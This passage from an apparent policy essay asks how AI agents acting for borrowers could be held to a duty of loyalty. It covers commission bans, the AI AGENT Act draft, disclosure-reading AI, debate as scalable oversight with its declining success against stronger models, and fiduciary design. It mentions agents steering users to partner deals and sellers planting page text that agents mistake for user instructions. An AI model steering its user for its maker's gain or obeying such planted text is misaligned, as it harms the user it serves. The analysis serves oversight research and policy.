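Clients with less money found advice harder to get. The Financial Advice Market Review, which the Treasury and the regulator published in 2016, reported that 32 per cent of advice firms required a minimum portfolio above £100,000, up from 13 per cent in 2013. A small client takes an adviser about as many hours as a large one, and many people who had accepted a hidden commission would not pay a visible fee. Dutch evaluations were also broadly favourable, though some customers preferred to go without advice once they saw its price.

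The ban may not explain all of this. The British reform also raised the qualifications advisers needed, which led some to retire, and interest in minimum portfolios might have grown anyway. Still, making a service visibly more expensive very likely affected who bought it.

AI could change this trade-off because serving an extra customer costs an AI company very little. A company that cannot take commissions might be able to serve a saver with £2,000 for a small subscription. But customers benefit only if the fee is lower than the harm it prevents. In the example of the company that measured its own bias, the commission cost the average customer about £9, so a £15 fee to remove it would leave that customer worse off unless loans also became cheaper.

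Removing commissions also leaves other incentives in place. An adviser who charges a percentage of a client's savings gains if the client invests money she should use to repay a debt. A company funded by subscriptions has a reason to make its agent hard to leave. But these conflicts are usually easier to understand than two hundred commission rates, so the SEC's policy of reducing complex conflicts before asking for consent becomes more realistic.

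### Consent that is narrow, expires and can be withdrawn

If the principal has to decide for herself, the law can still limit the harm from a mistake. Under the Model Rules, a client who has agreed to a conflict may withdraw her agreement at any time. A lawyer who represents several clients may then have to stop representing some or all of them, depending on the circumstances.

US Senator Mark Warner has proposed something similar for AI in the AI AGENT Act, which he introduced on 21 July 2026 after publishing a discussion draft in June. The draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), covers software that a user authorises to act for them on large online platforms. This authority must be documented, limited in scope and revocable. An agent may pass it to another company's system only with the user's express and specific permission, and the second system must then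 owe the same duties. This would give the borrower some protection when her agent hands work to subagents she has never heard of.

A limit works best if someone other than the principal can enforce it. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, an agent often uses its user's login details, so a bank cannot tell the two apart or refuse a request that goes beyond what the user allowed. They want agents to carry short-lived digital credentials that show who the user is, which company runs the agent and what the user has authorised. The bank could then reject a transfer of £5,000 from an agent with permission for £500. The draft act would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, to identify or write standards for such credentials, but they note that companies would not have to use them.

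If forty permissions each expire after a month, the borrower has to renew more than one a day and will probably stop reading them. She can revoke a permission, but she has no reason to if she never learns about Lender A's loan. Revoking also does not undo a five-year loan that the agent has already signed. Narrow consent therefore limits the damage a disloyal agent can do, but it does not help the borrower notice the disloyalty.

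### An AI that reads the disclosures

An AI system could also read disclosures on the principal's behalf. Busch argues in *AI Agents as Enablers of Personalized Law* that this weakens one of the main objections to mandated disclosure, which is that it overloads people with information, because software can process far more than they can. A borrower's system could go through two hundred commission schedules and tell her the three facts that affect her loan.

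Busch thinks that when an AI agent is buying, the law should require more detailed disclosure in a format that machines can read. He also considers relaxing disclosure duties, since the agent can look elsewhere for information, but thinks this would shift too much risk to consumers, whose protection would depend on the quality of their agents. European law has begun to move toward machine-readable disclosure. The Digital Services Act requires it for some information, and between 2026 and 2030 many products will need a digital "passport" listing their materials and repair options.

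Software that reads disclosures solves the problem of volume but does not make the disclosures true. If Lender B reports a commission of £80 when it pays £400, the software will read £80, so the borrower's protection still depends on a regulator who punishes false entries.

She also has to trust the reader. Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe a user who wants an item for less than $500. An agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys it at $450 because its company has a deal with the seller. The user is content because the price is under the limit. If the reader's maker had such deals, the reader would add a second conflict of interest to the first.

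Other companies can also interfere with an honest reader. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that sellers may write their pages to influence AI agents, and that language models sometimes mistake text on a page for an instruction from the user. A disclosure written for machines would be an obvious place to hide such text.

Trusting the reader is still easier to justify than trusting the agent. The reader has a smaller job, so a tester can plant known conflicts in a thousand documents and count how many it finds. Its maker can also sell it for a fee and take no money from lenders. The borrower needs a reader that understands disclosures at least as well as the company that wrote them, but it doesn't have to be capable of managing her finances.

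The AI AGENT Act would let the FTC recognise independent bodies to certify agents. No single agent provider or large platform could own or control a certifier, or supply most of its revenue. But a certifier could still earn all its revenue from ten agent companies in equal shares, which would give it good reason to avoid a reputation for strictness. Under the draft, certification creates only a presumption of compliance, which other evidence can overturn.

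### Two AI systems arguing before a judge

In a method called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Researchers hope it will be easier for an honest debater to expose a false claim than for a dishonest one to defend it. If the borrower's agent recommended Lender B, a second system would argue against the recommendation, and the borrower would have to follow only the points on which they disagreed.

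In a test by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), debaters argued about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges answered 88 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 60 per cent when they had neither the story nor a debate. The debaters could show the judge short passages that a program had checked against the text. The borrower could likewise settle a dispute about whether Lender A offered 7 per cent if she could see the offer, but she could not settle a dispute about whether the commission had influenced the agent.

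Experiments from 2025 suggest that the method gets less reliable as the gap in ability grows. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues had weaker language models oversee stronger ones in four games, including debate. They measured the gap with chess-style Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. They then estimated how well oversight would work if trusted models checked slightly stronger ones, step by step. Against a system 400 points ahead, the estimated success rate was about 52 per cent for debate and between 9 and 14 per cent for the other games, and it fell further against stronger systems.

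These were games between models, so the figures do not show how often a borrower would be fooled. Debate did much better than the other methods, and success declined gradually as the gap in ability widened. The result is still discouraging for a principal whose agent improves every few months while she does not. Two debaters built on the same model might also share a preference for large lenders, and neither would then challenge it.

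### A duty of loyalty on the companies

The measures so far mostly help someone judge the fiduciary's conduct. Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to regulate the conduct itself by placing a duty of loyalty on developers and deployers. They think courts are unlikely to create this duty from existing agency law, which requires the principal to control the agent directly, so Congress or a regulator would have to impose it.

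They propose four obligations. Companies should disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent. They should not let the agent steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. They should use the data the agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to other uses. In sensitive areas such as finance, they should get the user's agreement before the agent takes certain high-stakes actions.

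Only the rule against steering works without the principal's understanding. A borrower who cannot follow a disclosure will gain little from it, and she may approve a high-stakes action as readily as any other. The rule against steering would protect her even if she approved everything, but the word "materially" in that rule could still allow the agent that costs each customer £20.

The proposal covers a company only when its agent acts with a user's authority, and only within the task the user delegated. ERISA similarly binds people only to the extent that they perform certain functions. Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with finance and health care, and would require companies to report serious incidents to the FTC because users will seldom discover such incidents.

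The AI AGENT Act is stricter about consent. Under the June draft, an agent may not act in a way that benefits it to the user's detriment, causes the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. Nobody can waive these duties "by any form of user consent", and a company cannot lower a user's reasonable expectations through its terms of service. The agent must also keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request. Davis Wright Tremaine confirms that the duties in the bill Warner introduced cannot be waived.

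The draft has gaps as a law about loyalty. It forbids benefits to "the custodial user agent", which it defines as software, but software cannot receive money. Providers must take reasonable measures to make their agents comply, so the FTC could probably act against a company that took the £400, but the text would be clearer if it explicitly covered benefits to the company. It also requires a detriment to the user, while the traditional no-conflict rule applies even without harm. The draft covers only dealings with platforms that have more than 50 million American customers, so a loan from a small lender's website would fall outside it.

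A duty that nobody can waive also overrides the wishes of people who know what they want. Some borrowers might sensibly accept slightly worse recommendations in exchange for a free service, but the draft seems to forbid that. It lets companies charge users a fee, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties to push some companies towards subscriptions. As the British ban on commissions showed, some users will not pay. The bill was before the Senate's commerce committee when the firm wrote. It does not settle who bears the loss when an agent misunderstands an instruction.

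### Building loyalty into the system

A company under such a duty would have to design its system to fulfill that duty. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes a six-step procedure for this, which auditors can also use. The designer establishes the context where the system will work, identifies its principals, assesses their interests and decides how to combine those interests if they conflict. The designer then checks that the system serves the principals loyally and with suitable care.

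The loan agent's context is credit broking, and its principal is the borrower, not the lenders. The most important step here is assessing her interests. The company could learn them from what borrowers click on, but Benthall and Shekman point out that people may want a fiduciary precisely when they cannot act in their own best interests. An AI trained to maximise clicks can also learn to present choices in a way that obtains uninformed consent, without anyone intending it. Benthall and Shekman suggest combining data with legal standards of what a reasonable person in the principal's position would want. Trustees already follow such a standard, the prudent investor rule, which ties their duty of care to accepted methods of managing a portfolio.

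Benthall and Shekman hold that a principal's consent is not enough to fulfil a fiduciary's duty, and that the interface must also make it as likely as possible that she consents only when doing so is in her interests. They prefer a system that uses judgement over one that merely obeys. For example, an email provider might keep deleted messages for a short time in case the user deleted them by accident.

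That approach could become overbearing. Erickson accepts that a fiduciary chatbot should refuse some requests, but thinks it should act as an adviser rather than a moral authority and still give people information that might harm them, such as advice on vaping products. A borrower may prefer a local lender that charges 8 per cent because it once helped her family, and an agent that counted only interest payments would treat her choice as a mistake. She still has to tell the agent what she cares about, but that is much easier than judging its conflicts of interest.

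Benthall and Shekman say that their procedure is at best necessary for complying with the law, and never sufficient. A company could follow all six steps and still train an agent that behaves differently from its design.

### Can a technology company be loyal to its users?

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and the law professor David Pozen questioned proposals to make platforms such as Facebook fiduciaries for the people whose data they hold. The platforms' directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, and Khan and Pozen doubted that they could also serve users whose interests conflict with the shareholders'. A doctor can earn a living by treating patients well, but a company that sells targeted advertising profits from keeping users' attention and collecting their data. Khan and Pozen also feared that a vague duty of loyalty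 would make the platforms look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as limiting the platforms' size or changing their business models.

Benthall and Shekman answer the objection about shareholders by arguing that directors must obey the law in any case, and that breaking it costs shareholders money. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that hospitals and financial firms already manage duties to patients or clients alongside duties to shareholders. These replies show that the two duties can coexist in law, but they do not remove the incentive, which is the stronger part of Khan and Pozen's argument. A company that earns £400 whenever it steers a borrower to Lender B will keep looking for ways to do so that the law does not catch.

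The objection is weaker for an agent funded by subscriptions, because it has less to gain from disloyalty. It is also weaker where users can leave. Besides imposing duties, the AI AGENT Act would require large platforms to admit rival agents on fair terms. A borrower who distrusted a platform's own assistant could then use a different one there. She would still need to judge which agent was more loyal, and certification and testing could help her more with that than her own experience.

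The table shows which substitutes can address each way a principal's consent fails when her fiduciary is far more capable than she is. "Yes" means the substitute can do so even if she understands almost nothing.

| Substitute | Too many facts | Claims she cannot check | Wording that sways her | Too many decisions | Bias nobody knows about | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent advice | Yes, if the adviser can follow them | Partly | Yes | No | No | A fee for each decision |
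| Fairness test after consent | Yes | Yes, where comparable deals exist | Yes | Partly, by sampling | Partly, by sampling | Uncertainty for honest fiduciaries |
| Ban on the conflict | Yes | Partly, since payments leave records | Yes | Yes | No | Useful deals lost, choice overridden |
| Approval by an outsider | Yes | Yes, if it runs its own tests | Partly | Only by type of decision | Partly, by testing | Delay, and a trustworthy approver |
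| Removing the payment | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Visible fees, less advice for small clients |
| Narrow, revocable consent | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Repeated requests |
| AI that reads disclosures | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | A trustworthy reader |
| Debate between AI systems | Partly | Partly, and less as the gap grows | Partly | No | Only if the debaters do not share it | The judge's time |
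| Duty of loyalty on companies | Yes | Partly, with records and audits | Yes | Yes | Partly, if the duty includes testing | Strong enforcement, choice overridden |
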